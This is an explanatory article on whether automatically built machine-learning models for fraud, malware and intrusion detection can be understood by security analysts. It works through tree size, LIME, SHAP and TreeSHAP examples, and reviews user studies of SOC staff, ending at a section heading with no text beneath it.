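# Interpretability of automatically built machine-learning models in security

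## How automated tools build a security model, and who must read its verdicts

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses, tunes and combines machine-learning models for a dataset with little human input. Security teams can use it to build detectors for fraud, malware, phishing and network intrusion. Interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow a model's own workings, matters here because the analysts who act on a detector's output know fraud or malware but not necessarily machine learning. AutoML appeals to teams because it lets them do without a machine-learning specialist, but they then also lack the person who could have explained the model.

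Most such detectors learn from labelled examples. Suppose an online shop has records of 100,000 past card payments and knows which were fraudulent. It describes each payment by its features, which are measured properties such as the amount, the age of the account and whether the billing and shipping addresses match. A learning algorithm searches the records for combinations of features that separate the frauds from the rest, perhaps large first purchases on day-old accounts, shipped to a new address. The result is a model, a procedure that takes the features of a new payment and returns a score. The shop decides what to do at each level of score. A malware detector works the same way, with files in place of payments and features such as a file's size or the operating-system functions it imports.

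### What the software automates

Turning raw records into a score takes a sequence of steps, called a pipeline, and someone has to make choices at each one. *AMLB*, a benchmark of nine AutoML tools (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022), describes the manual process as preparing the data, selecting an algorithm, and then tuning its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. The best choices depend on the dataset and on each other, so the work is slow even for experts. AutoML is meant to save experts time and to let novices train good models.

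AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sold Amazon Fraud Detector to novices as a way to build fraud-detection models automatically. According to AWS's *Amazon Fraud Detector features*, the customer needs no coding or machine-learning experience. They upload a dataset and pick a model type, and the software does the rest, from validating the data to deploying the finished model. AWS closed the product to new customers on November 7, 2025. AWS's *Amazon Fraud Detector availability change* recommends AutoGluon, an open-source AutoML library, as a replacement.

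Support from automated tools is most uneven in the early steps of building a model. *AutoML in Cybersecurity* (Saad, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open-source tools and found that most offer only limited help with preparing data. Some clean the data. AutoGluon, for instance, drops duplicate features and features that never vary. Several also do feature engineering, which means making new features from the ones supplied. MLJAR builds what it calls golden features from pairs of existing ones, and TPOT adds polynomial terms. Feature engineering is awkward with security data. Treating a network port number as a quantity, for example, makes no sense, since port 443 is not "more" than port 80.

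Choosing and tuning the model is where the tools do most of their work, and that task has an exact statement. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, called it the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization problem, or CASH:

$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\ D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

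Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of candidate algorithms and $\Lambda^{(j)}$ the set of possible settings for algorithm $A^{(j)}$. The software cuts the labelled data into $k$ equal parts. In round $i$ it sets part $i$ aside as $D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$, trains on the rest, $D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$, and measures the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on part $i$. In Auto-WEKA the loss is the misclassification rate, the share of cases the model gets wrong. The solution is the algorithm and settings with the lowest average loss over the $k$ rounds.

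No computer can try every combination, so Auto-WEKA fits a rough statistical model of how the loss depends on the settings and uses it to pick a promising candidate. It then measures the candidate's loss, updates the statistical model and repeats the process until the time budget runs out.

The formula does not include readability. Auto-WEKA's 39 candidate algorithms included some very readable ones, such as the decision stump, a tree with a single split. But if a ten-branch tree misclassifies 3.1 percent of cases and a forest of 500 trees misclassifies 2.9 percent, the tool picks the forest, no matter how small the difference. A user who wants a readable model can change either the loss or the list of candidates. The loss would need a penalty for models that are hard to follow, but Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024), arguing in *Position* for a more human-centred AutoML, note that interpretability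 is hard to express in advance as part of a single number. Most of the AutoGluon presets that AWS documents for its machine-learning platform trade accuracy against speed, but one, which the user has to know to ask for, is named "interpretable" and limits the candidates to rule-based models.

*mlr3mbo* (2026) still describes CASH as the basis of most AutoML frameworks. *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines* (2025) extends CASH to cover fine-tuning and combining models, but the goal is still to minimise a loss such as validation error.

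AutoGluon does no pipeline search or tuning, according to Gijsbers and colleagues. It trains a preset collection of models and stacks them in layers. Models in the first layer learn from the data, models in the second learn from the data plus the first layer's predictions, and a final layer combines the second layer's outputs. A stacked ensemble like this has no single set of rules that a person could read. The newest version moves further away from readable rules. AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* recommends, for users with a graphics processor, a preset led by tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained beforehand on many tables. The release notes rank this preset by win rate and speed.

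### The two jobs

Fraud analysts see only some of the transactions, usually because the system has two score thresholds. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes a rule under which the system automatically approves transactions at or below the lower threshold, automatically blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for one large online merchant, whose model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), scored payments from 0 to 1000. The merchant automatically approved everything under 500, which was 82.1 percent of transactions, and set the threshold for automatic rejection at 617, which covered another 3.2 percent. Analysts reviewed the payments that scored in between,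 along with some that the merchant's own rules had flagged.

For each payment, the analyst has the addresses, the items, the apparent location of the buyer's internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the payment, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may do further research or contact the customer. If the analyst approves a fraud, the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge to the card processor and risks attracting more fraudsters. If the analyst rejects an honest customer, the merchant may lose the sale, and sometimes the customer for good. Escalation is much more likely to end in the right decision but takes far longer. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted it as ten minutes per case.

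A score of 560 is little help with any of this. The analyst learns only that the payment fell in the model's uncertain range, which was already clear because it was in the queue. The score does not identify which detail raised it. A gift might explain a mismatch between the two addresses, but a device with a history of disputed payments probably has no innocent explanation. The analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed wanted more context, such as whether the features behind a score fitted the organisation's past decisions and whether the underlying information was accurate.

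Malware analysts have a less uniform job. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 of them at 18 companies and grouped all but one by their goal. One analyst mainly extracted a file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents) and any network addresses inside it, and added them to blocklists. Twelve worked out what the file does, in order to write detection signatures, assign the file to a known malware family or report to a client. Seven tracked the techniques of particular attackers across many attacks. Samples arrive faster than anyone can study them, so they are triaged first. Variants of known malware go to the back of the queue, and files too complicated for basic checks go to a more specialised team. Botacin (2024), in *What do malware analysts want from academia?*, describes the role similarly, with reports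 and signatures as its most common products.

These analysts ask whether a file can log keystrokes or take screenshots, whether it changes the Windows registry, and which domain it contacts over what protocol. A verdict of "malicious, 0.97" doesn't include this information. It may be enough to quarantine the file, but not to write a signature that catches the next variant or to tell a client what the intruder could have taken.

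Explaining the score may not close that gap either. Many file detectors use static features, which software reads off a file without running it. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) notes that static inspection can only infer behaviour, not observe it. Even an accurate explanation of such a detector's verdict would point to an odd import or an unusual file structure, and the analyst would still have to work out what the program does with it.

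### What there is to explain, and two ways of explaining it

A fraud analyst reviewing a payment wants an explanation of one verdict. The manager who sets the thresholds and writes the fraud rules needs to understand what the model relies on in general and which frauds it is likely to miss. Whoever has to vouch for the AutoML tool may ask why it chose this model over the others it tried. An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. For example, AWS says that Amazon Fraud Detector ranked a model's inputs by their impact on its performance. That ranking helps the manager understand the model in general, but it doesn't explain to the analyst why a particular payment scored 560.

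Lindauer and colleagues similarly distinguish the interpretability of the final model from that of the learning algorithm, the AutoML system's choices, and the system's performance across many datasets. They expect subject-matter experts to care most about the final model, and machine-learning practitioners to also want to know why the system returned it. Their scheme puts interpreting a single verdict and interpreting a whole model on the same level, but it is useful to separate the two in security work because different people need them.

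A model's predictions can be explained in two ways. The first is to use a white-box model, a single model that people can in principle read, such as a small tree, a short list of rules or a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability). Anyone who traces a payment through a small tree is following the computation itself, so the explanation always matches the model. The second is post-hoc explanation, which applies a separate method after training to explain a prediction. SHAP and LIME, the common methods of feature attribution, estimate how much each feature contributed to a score. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the verdict. Post-hoc methods work on models that nobody could read, but their explanations are separate from the model and can misdescribe it.

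A model's type does not determine how readable it is. A decision tree with thousands of branches is nominally a white box but is too large to read in practice. A short tree can also be opaque if its branches test automatically engineered features, such as the product of two unrelated measurements. Saad and colleagues warn that automated feature engineering may make models harder to explain.

### The argument

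Saad and colleagues make the case for interpretable AutoML in security in two short paragraphs. It comes down to four claims:

1. Analysts need to know why a detector flagged a transaction or a file, so that they can design effective policies and countermeasures.
2. Simple decision trees can be transparent, but real threats are often complex enough to require deep or large trees, which are hard to interpret.
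3. "If explanations require ML experts, the value of AutoML diminishes."
4. AutoML pipelines often generate models that are harder to interpret than the ones experts craft.

They conclude that AutoML tools must have interpretability built in.

The "need" in the opening claim could mean that analysts want explanations or that explanations help them make better decisions. Analysts may want explanations, and feel more confident with them, without deciding any better. To justify building interpretability into the tools, and perhaps losing some accuracy, explanations would have to improve what analysts do. The claim also mixes two kinds of explanation. Explaining why the detector flagged a particular file concerns one verdict, while setting a policy requires some understanding of the whole model, because the policy will apply to cases nobody has seen yet.

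The claim that threats require large trees is partly about accuracy. It holds only if small trees and rule lists do noticeably worse on security data, and Saad and colleagues make it without showing such a comparison.

The point about specialists seems right, but much depends on when a specialist is needed. If a specialist could set up a display of post-hoc explanations once, or if the tool came with one, analysts might manage alone afterward. The loss of value that Saad and colleagues describe would then occur only if the display took training to read, or misled people without that training.

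They cite two earlier papers for the comparison with expert-built models, but their own experiments measured accuracy and running time, not how well anyone could read the results. The argument depends less on this comparison than it might seem, because even if expert-built models are just as opaque, a team that used AutoML to avoid hiring an expert has no expert to ask about a strange verdict.

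## Why deep trees become unreadable, and what feature attributions put in their place

Saad and colleagues say that decision trees for real threats often become too large to interpret. How soon this happens depends on whether the reader wants to follow one verdict or understand the whole model.

### From one small tree to 500

Suppose the online shop trains a tree on its 100,000 past payments and allows it two levels of tests. The tree tests whether the shipping address is new to the account and then, on either side, whether the amount is over $400. That gives four endpoints, called leaves. The score at each leaf is the share of past payments there that turned out to be fraudulent. (The fraud rate is far higher than a real shop's, to keep the numbers easy.)

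| Shipping address | Amount | Past payments | Frauds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | $400 or less | 80,000 | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| Known | Over $400 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| New | $400 or less | 8,000 | 1,600 | 0.20 |
| New | Over $400 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 |

A payment of $620 to a new address falls in the last leaf and scores 0.60. The analyst can see from the path that the address is new, the amount is over $400, and 60 percent of past payments like that were fraudulent. The four rows are the entire model, so the manager who sets the shop's policy can also see at a glance that a large amount matters little when the address is known.

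A binary tree of depth $d$ has up to $2^d$ leaves, which is 16 at depth 4 and 1,048,576 at depth 20. The shop's tree would have far fewer than a million, because every leaf needs at least one past payment, but even 100,000 leaves at 50 to a page would fill 2,000 pages. A single verdict from the depth-20 tree, however, rests on at most 20 tests, and on fewer conditions once the analyst merges repeated ones ("over $400", "over $550" and "at most $700" become "over $550 and at most $700"). With some patience, the analyst could still follow a single verdict in a tree too large for the manager to understand as a whole.

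Ensembles also lack a single path to follow. An ensemble of 500 trees of depth 6 sends each payment down 500 paths and applies up to 3,000 tests to it. A random forest averages the 500 results, while gradient boosting adds them. Each boosted tree only corrects the errors of the trees before it, so its leaves mean little on their own. Rewriting the ensemble as a list of rules wouldn't help because, as Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, the length of a single rule can then grow with the combined depth of all the trees.

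### Redundant tests on a path

A path can contain more tests than are needed to explain the verdict. Suppose the shop blocks payments that score above 0.5 and approves the rest. A $50 payment to a known address goes through two tests before it is approved, but the known address alone was enough, since both leaves on the known-address side have scores below 0.5. The small amount alone would also have been enough.

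Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, called such paths explanation-redundant. The remedy is to look for a minimal sufficient reason. Take a path that ends in verdict $c$, and let $S_i$ be the values that the path allows for feature $i$. A set $X$ of features on the path is a sufficient reason if

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i \in S_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

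where $\kappa(x)$ is the tree's verdict on case $x$. In words, any case that meets the conditions in $X$ gets the same verdict, whatever its other features are. The reason is minimal if nobody can drop a feature from $X$ without breaking this.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that better tree-building cannot always remove the redundancy. Suppose a shop blocks a payment if any one of $m$ warning signs is present. Whichever sign the tree tests first, the payment is blocked if that sign is present; otherwise the same problem remains with $m-1$ signs. The longest path to a block therefore passes through $m-1$ absent signs before reaching the one that is present, even though that sign alone is enough to block the payment. This holds for any order of tests, so every tree that gets all cases right has such a path.

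Finding a minimal reason is easy, however. The program starts with all the features on the path and drops them one at a time, putting back any whose removal makes a leaf with a different verdict reachable. For one of the two tree-building tools that Izza and colleagues tried, removing the redundancy from a whole tree took an average of 0.06 seconds, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree.

Across 67 public datasets, 32.1 percent of paths contained redundant tests with one tool and 46.9 percent with the other. In four published trees from methods that optimise for small size, 55 to 75 percent of paths did. Removing redundant tests shortens some deep paths much more than others. In a tree for diagnosing thyroid disease, one path of 40 tests was reduced to five or six features. In a tree of depth 29 trained on network-intrusion records, paths of 23 to 27 tests still needed 11 to 13 features.

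Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. The conclusion depends heavily on that definition, because a path with a redundant test is still a correct account of what the tree did, and a person can still follow it. An analyst can't see the shorter reason from the path alone and has to trust the program that checked the rest of the tree. There may also be more than one minimal reason. A ten-test path in a tree about insurance customers had 39.

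### What people can do with a tree

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), reports the main experiment on tree size. They recruited 69 researchers, university staff and students in computing, 52 of whom finished all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into classes such as birds and reptiles, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. In the easiest task, people used a tree to classify an animal. In others, they worked out which properties would have to change to put an animal in another class, checked a statement against the tree, or looked for unusual members of a class, such as flightless birds.

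When people classified an animal with a decision tree, the depth of the leaf they needed mattered most. A deeper leaf significantly raised answer times in 13 of 18 comparisons and difficulty ratings in 16, but it had no effect on accuracy, which was 97.6 percent. The number of leaves mattered most when people judged the tree as a whole. Across 11 trees, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the average difficulty rating, compared with 0.57 for the depth of the tree.

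To find unusual animals, participants had to scan most of the tree, and only 72.8 percent of those answers were correct. Data-mining experts got 89 percent right and students 64 percent, but both groups classified animals almost without error. So even with small trees, training seems to matter much more for answering questions about the model than for following one path to classify an animal.

People also rated a tree with meaningful feature names above the same tree with meaningless ones, by an average of 1.54 on a scale from −3 to 3. This supports Saad and colleagues' warning about automated feature engineering.

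A tree may not be the best format even for a small model. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked business students with no experience of these formats to classify a case, check a statement against a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. They measured the students' accuracy, speed and confidence. According to Piltaver and colleagues' summary, the students did best with decision tables in which each case matches exactly one row, like the table for the shop's tree above.

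Neither experiment involved security analysts, and Piltaver and colleagues caution against extending their results to large trees. The evidence shows that comprehension gets harder as trees grow from 3 to 11 leaves, but not at what size a fraud analyst would give up.

### Small trees, built with more care

One reply to Saad and colleagues is that many trees are larger than they need to be. The usual way to build one is greedy: the software picks the test that best separates frauds from the rest, then does the same on each branch, and never goes back. A poor choice at the top can cost many extra tests further down. Newer methods compare whole trees instead. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, look for the tree $T$ that minimises

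$$L(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[T(x_i) \neq y_i\right] + \lambda\, S(T)$$

The sum divided by $N$ is the share of the $N$ training cases that the tree gets wrong, and $S(T)$ is the tree's number of leaves. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least 0.1 percentage points. The standard AutoML objective has no such penalty for complexity.

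Finding an optimal tree is slow because the number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth. Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices do little harm near the leaves but a lot near the top. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly only for the upper tests, assuming greedy choices below them, and then improves the lower branches. With a depth limit of 5, it was often over 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with a negligible loss of accuracy. They cite earlier work that put the average accuracy gap between greedy and optimal trees at one to two percentage points, and at ten on some datasets. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) also found that tuned optimal trees are smaller and more accurate on average, and that the advantage does not fade with more data.

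Whether one optimised tree can match an ensemble depends on the data. Heile and colleagues compared single trees with XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting library, and with their own hybrid. In the hybrid, a small tree classifies the cases it can and passes the rest to a second small tree, and so on, until XGBoost classifies whatever is left. The table gives each method's accuracy on three security datasets and one consumer credit dataset. In these results, XGBoost classifies at most a quarter of the hybrid's cases.

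| Task | Single tree | Hybrid | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 96.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Home-equity credit risk | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |

On the credit data, the single tree is almost as good as XGBoost. Heile and colleagues say that simple models do best in noisy domains like this, where similar cases often turn out differently and a complex model has little extra to find. The security datasets show gaps of about one to three points, which gives Saad and colleagues some support. The two-point gap on the website data means that, out of 10,000 websites, the single tree would misjudge about 470 and XGBoost about 270. Some teams would accept about 200 more errors for a model they can read, and others couldn't. Overall accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms, so these figures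 don't show which kind of error a team would be accepting.

The hybrid recovers nearly all of the difference, but its readable part may not cover the cases an analyst most needs to understand. The small trees pass on the hard payments, which are probably overrepresented in the review queue.

### LIME

For a model with no readable path, the usual recourse is feature attribution. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a small readable model to the large one's behaviour around a single case. To explain the $620 payment, the software takes these steps:

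1. It makes several thousand altered copies of the payment, some with a known address, some with a smaller amount, and some with both.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of the features to the recorded scores, and reports the coefficients as the explanation.

LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$, where $f(z)$ is the real model's score for copy $z$ and $\pi(z)$ is the copy's weight. It usually also limits $g$ to a few features to keep the explanation short.

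LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model, including a stacked ensemble. However, the result depends on choices the analyst never sees. A second run draws different copies and can give different coefficients. Someone also has to decide how fast the weights fall with distance. And because the software alters features independently, many copies may be impossible payments, such as a first purchase on an account with fifty earlier orders.

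### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Here the "members" are features and the "winnings" are the difference between the payment's score and a base score. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

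$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ take their values from this payment and the rest take theirs from a reference payment. The bracket is the change in score when feature $i$ is added to those already in $S$. The fraction weights these changes so that their sum is an average over every order in which the features could be added.

For the shop's tree, let the reference be a small order to a known address. The base score is then 0.05. A new address alone gives 0.20, a high amount alone gives 0.10, and the two together give 0.60. There are only two orders to average:

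- The address adds 0.15 if it comes first (0.20 − 0.05) and 0.50 if it comes second (0.60 − 0.10). Its share is 0.325.
- The amount adds 0.05 if it comes first (0.10 − 0.05) and 0.40 if it comes second (0.60 − 0.20). Its share is 0.225.

The shares sum to 0.55, the difference between 0.60 and 0.05. SHAP shares always add up in this way, which is one of the method's main attractions.

But most of the risk came from the combination. Separately, the address adds 0.15 and the amount 0.05, or 0.20 in total. The other 0.35 appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally, adding 0.175 to each feature's share. The two shares would be the same for a different model, in which a new address always added 0.325 and a high amount always added 0.225.

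This could mislead an analyst. Suppose they learn that the customer has just moved house and decide to disregard the new address. Based on the display, they would subtract 0.325 from the score and get 0.275, but the tree's actual score for a large payment to a known address is 0.10. The path through the small tree would have shown them the right rule, because it keeps the two conditions together.

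SHAP has an extension that reports interactions between pairs of features separately. With 30 features, though, there are 435 pairs to report.

### How TreeSHAP makes this fast

The formula sums over every subset of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. TreeSHAP, a later algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, avoids going through them all for trees, because only the features tested on the way to a leaf affect that leaf's contribution. The algorithm goes down the tree once and tracks, at each branch, the proportion of subsets of each size that would lead there. The work is proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the depth. An ensemble's shares are the sums of its trees' shares, so 500 trees of depth 6, with 64 leaves each, take about $500 \times 64 \times 6^2$, or 1.2 million steps. A computer does that in a fraction of a second, and the answer is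 exact for the chosen definition of $v$, with no random sampling.

The standard version needs no reference payment. When the tree splits on a feature outside $S$, the algorithm follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of training payments that went each way. For example, if the amount is high and the address is unknown, the shop's tree gives $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.15$. The base score becomes the average over all past payments, 0.078.

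TreeSHAP works only on trees and tree ensembles, so an automatically built stacked ensemble that also contains neural networks needs a slower, approximate method. For gradient boosting, the attributions are often in log-odds, the scale on which the model adds up its trees. Log-odds are hard to read without statistical training.

TreeInterpreter is an older and simpler method for trees that Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested with fraud analysts. It follows the payment's path through the tree and, at each split, credits the change in the average score to the feature tested there. In the shop's tree, the average is 0.078 at the top, 0.28 among payments to new addresses and 0.60 at the leaf. It therefore credits 0.202 to the address and 0.320 to the amount.

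### Why the methods disagree

TreeInterpreter ranks the amount first, while SHAP ranks the address first. Both calculations are correct, but they divide the credit by different rules, and TreeInterpreter's rule depends on the order of the tests. If the shop's tree tested the amount before the address, it would have the same four leaves and give every payment the same score, but TreeInterpreter's ranking would be reversed.

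The table shows how each method explains the $620 payment. The LIME result is based on the assumptions that the four possible copies are equally common and that a copy's weight halves with each altered feature.

| Method | New address | High amount |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with a small order to a known address | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| TreeSHAP, compared with the average payment | 0.326 | 0.196 |
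| TreeInterpreter, address tested first | 0.202 | 0.320 |
| TreeInterpreter, amount tested first | 0.417 | 0.105 |
| LIME | 0.383 | 0.283 |

LIME's numbers are larger because they are slopes near this payment, where changing either feature has a big effect, and they don't have to sum to 0.55 or any other total. In real models, attributions can also differ because fraud features often overlap, such as the card's country and the internet connection's country, and methods differ in how they share credit between two features that carry much the same information.

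None of these numbers is a sufficient reason in the sense of Izza and colleagues, because even the feature with the largest share may not guarantee the verdict. Izza and colleagues warn that LIME and SHAP explanations are not guaranteed to be rigorous, and cite cases in which such explanations were logically wrong about the model.

Specialists run into these conflicts too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of the practitioners interviewed said they encountered disagreeing explanations in their daily work. In the accompanying online study, 86 percent of responses showed practitioners either using an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve the conflict. A security team without a specialist can avoid the conflict by showing its analysts only one method, but someone still chooses that method for them, perhaps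 just by accepting the tool's default.

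## What analysts and regulators ask of an explanation

For the $620 payment, a SHAP display shows the analyst that the new address added 0.325 to the score. Researchers have asked security staff whether they want this kind of information and what they would do with it. Most of these studies concern security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's networks and systems for signs of attack. In some cases, EU law also requires an explanation for the customer whose payment or account a system blocks, but an explanation that satisfies the customer may be of little use to the analyst.

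### Checking the model or understanding the attack

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners recruited between November 2021 and September 2022. All had at least a year's experience with tools that separate malicious files, traffic or websites from benign ones. Only two had the job title of security analyst. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester, who breaks into systems to find weaknesses.

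The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help. The table gives the number of participants, out of 18, for each answer.

| Explanation | Example for a suspicious file | Would help | Would use it to check the model | Had seen it in a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | It contacts a server known to belong to attackers | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| Confidence | The model is 90 percent sure | 14 | 6 | 7 |
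| Similar examples | It resembles three known malware files | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| History | It turned up in earlier attacks | 16 | 2 | 4 |

Ten participants would use explanations to check whether the model was correct, and nine would use them to understand the security event itself. People checking a model want to know whether it has learned sensible features, while those investigating an attack want to know who is behind it, which machines the attackers have reached and which network addresses to block. One manager said that for most people a machine-learning alert is like a "check engine light", because it shows that something is wrong but not what the problem is.

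A single feature can help an analyst both check the verdict and respond to the attack. If the explanation points to a known attacker's server, the analyst can see that the verdict is well supported and can also block the server. An unusual file structure may support the verdict equally well, but it gives the analyst nothing to block. Five participants would use highlighted features or history to learn about an attack, and five would use similar examples. Nobody mentioned using the confidence score for this.

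Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues thought existing explanation methods helped mainly with checking the model. To understand an attack, they wanted links to earlier incidents and how colleagues had handled them, a timeline of related events, and advice on what to do next. Mink and colleagues conclude that researchers have worked mostly on explaining models and neglected explaining events.

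More practical advice can also do more damage when it is wrong. One engineer worried that a mistaken explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. The manager who asked for specific addresses and ports to block also called such advice riskier than a general explanation. Another manager saw little need for specific advice because the team already had playbooks, which are approved procedures for common incidents.

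The interviews also suggest that the benefits of white-box models are limited. Participants generally found it easier to trace an alert to a rule than to a machine-learning model, but less so when the rules were complex or somebody else had written them. One described staff looking for the author of a detection rule to ask what it meant. An automatically built rule list would be easier to trace than a stacked ensemble, but analysts would have no author to ask about its rules.

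Participants also cared about more than explanations. Ten said a tool's accuracy affected whether they chose it, and ten said the same of usability, which includes how well they could understand its output. They were especially ready to drop a tool that raised too many false alarms. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also found that SOC staff had to check large numbers of false alarms by hand. An explanation might speed up that checking, but fewer false alarms would help more directly.

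### Later studies of SOC staff

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24. Many SOCs have three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 sorts incoming alerts, tier 2 investigates the serious ones, and tier 3 hunts for threats that the alerts missed. Nine interviewees worked in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3.

Staff in security operations centers (SOCs) mostly wanted a short summary, the evidence of an attack and the next steps. They rarely mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions while working on a live alert. One tier-2 analyst would look at the main analysis and recommended actions first and leave feature scores for later. A SOC manager wanted to know how the tool had arrived at its confidence percentage, including which logs or past incidents supported it.

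Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a failed attempt to log in to a machine as "admin", which is not a valid user there. SHAP would give high values to "invalid user", "admin" and the sender's network address. All three are already in the log entry, so the analyst learns which parts of it the model weighed most but nothing new about the login. Rastogi and colleagues propose an explanation that adds that the same address has tried other machines and matches a known password-guessing campaign. The analyst could act on these facts, but an attribution method could supply them only if the model already had them as features.

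An AutoML tool given only a table of features can explain a verdict only in terms of that table. To add other context, someone has to connect the tool to the organisation's logs, its past cases and outside reports on attackers. This work requires knowledge of the organisation's systems more than of machine learning, and a general-purpose AutoML tool is unlikely to do it by itself.

Analysts' preferences also varied with their role. Tier-1 staff preferred brief summaries, tier 2 wanted explanations of how several alerts were connected, and tier 3 wanted details of the model. The tier-3 finding is tentative because only four interviewees came from that tier. Recruitment may also have skewed the results, since Rastogi and colleagues asked participants to invite other analysts, which tends to favour people with good professional networks.

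In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 24 participants compared several styles of explanation. They called a confidence score alone "helpful but insufficient", especially for ambiguous or high-risk alerts, and praised counterfactuals as a way to test the model's logic against their own. They found plain-prose explanations quick to read, though several practitioners hesitated to trust them.

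*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, names three persistent barriers to using explanations: the explanations are poorly integrated with analysts' tools, don't match the concepts analysts work with, and slow down live investigations. The survey suggests that language models could translate feature attributions into analysts' terms. In one system it describes, researchers gave a language model extra information about the network protocol and the context of an event. Analysts judged the resulting explanations more accurate and more useful than the baseline model's. Translation alone would make the failed-login explanation easier to read but would not add any mention of the password-guessing campaign.

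These studies recruited SOC staff, not payment fraud analysts. Fraud analysts usually decide on one order at a time, so they may need less explanation of how alerts are connected. Both groups seem to want context, though, since the fraud analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed wanted it too.

### How rarely researchers consult users

Researchers seldom test explanations with the security staff they are designed for. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, examined more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security and classified 75 of them in detail. Of these 75, 58 percent aimed to help the people who use a model, such as analysts. Only 14 percent of the reviewed papers included a user study, and the median study had eight participants.

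Eight people are enough to reveal that a display is confusing, but too few to measure a moderate improvement in decisions. Suppose each of them judges 20 cases with an explanation and 20 without, and the explanation really raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent. Treating all the decisions as independent, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{160} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{160}} \approx 0.048$$

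or almost five percentage points. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, the study would miss the improvement nearly half the time. Differences between people and between cases could make the result less certain still.

The 14 percent is not an exact figure for the whole field, because Nadeem and colleagues chose papers to represent each area, but their other findings suggest the same neglect. In 17 papers, the researchers did not specify whom the explanations were for. In six more, they assumed that the model's builder would also be its user. AutoML makes that assumption especially doubtful, since the tool does most of the building and the analyst may never have built a model.

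Some of the displays would also be hard to use without training. One system let malware analysts explore the paths through about 100 trees in a random forest, which Nadeem and colleagues thought did little to clarify what the model was doing. Another was simpler, only plotting errors and listing the strangest features of a case, but analysts could still need a full day to get used to it. A day's training costs much less than a machine-learning specialist, so needing it does not by itself defeat the purpose of AutoML.

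Three years later, Rastogi and colleagues still complained that many studies measured the accuracy or robustness of models but not how analysts perceived or used the explanations.

### What AutoML users say they need

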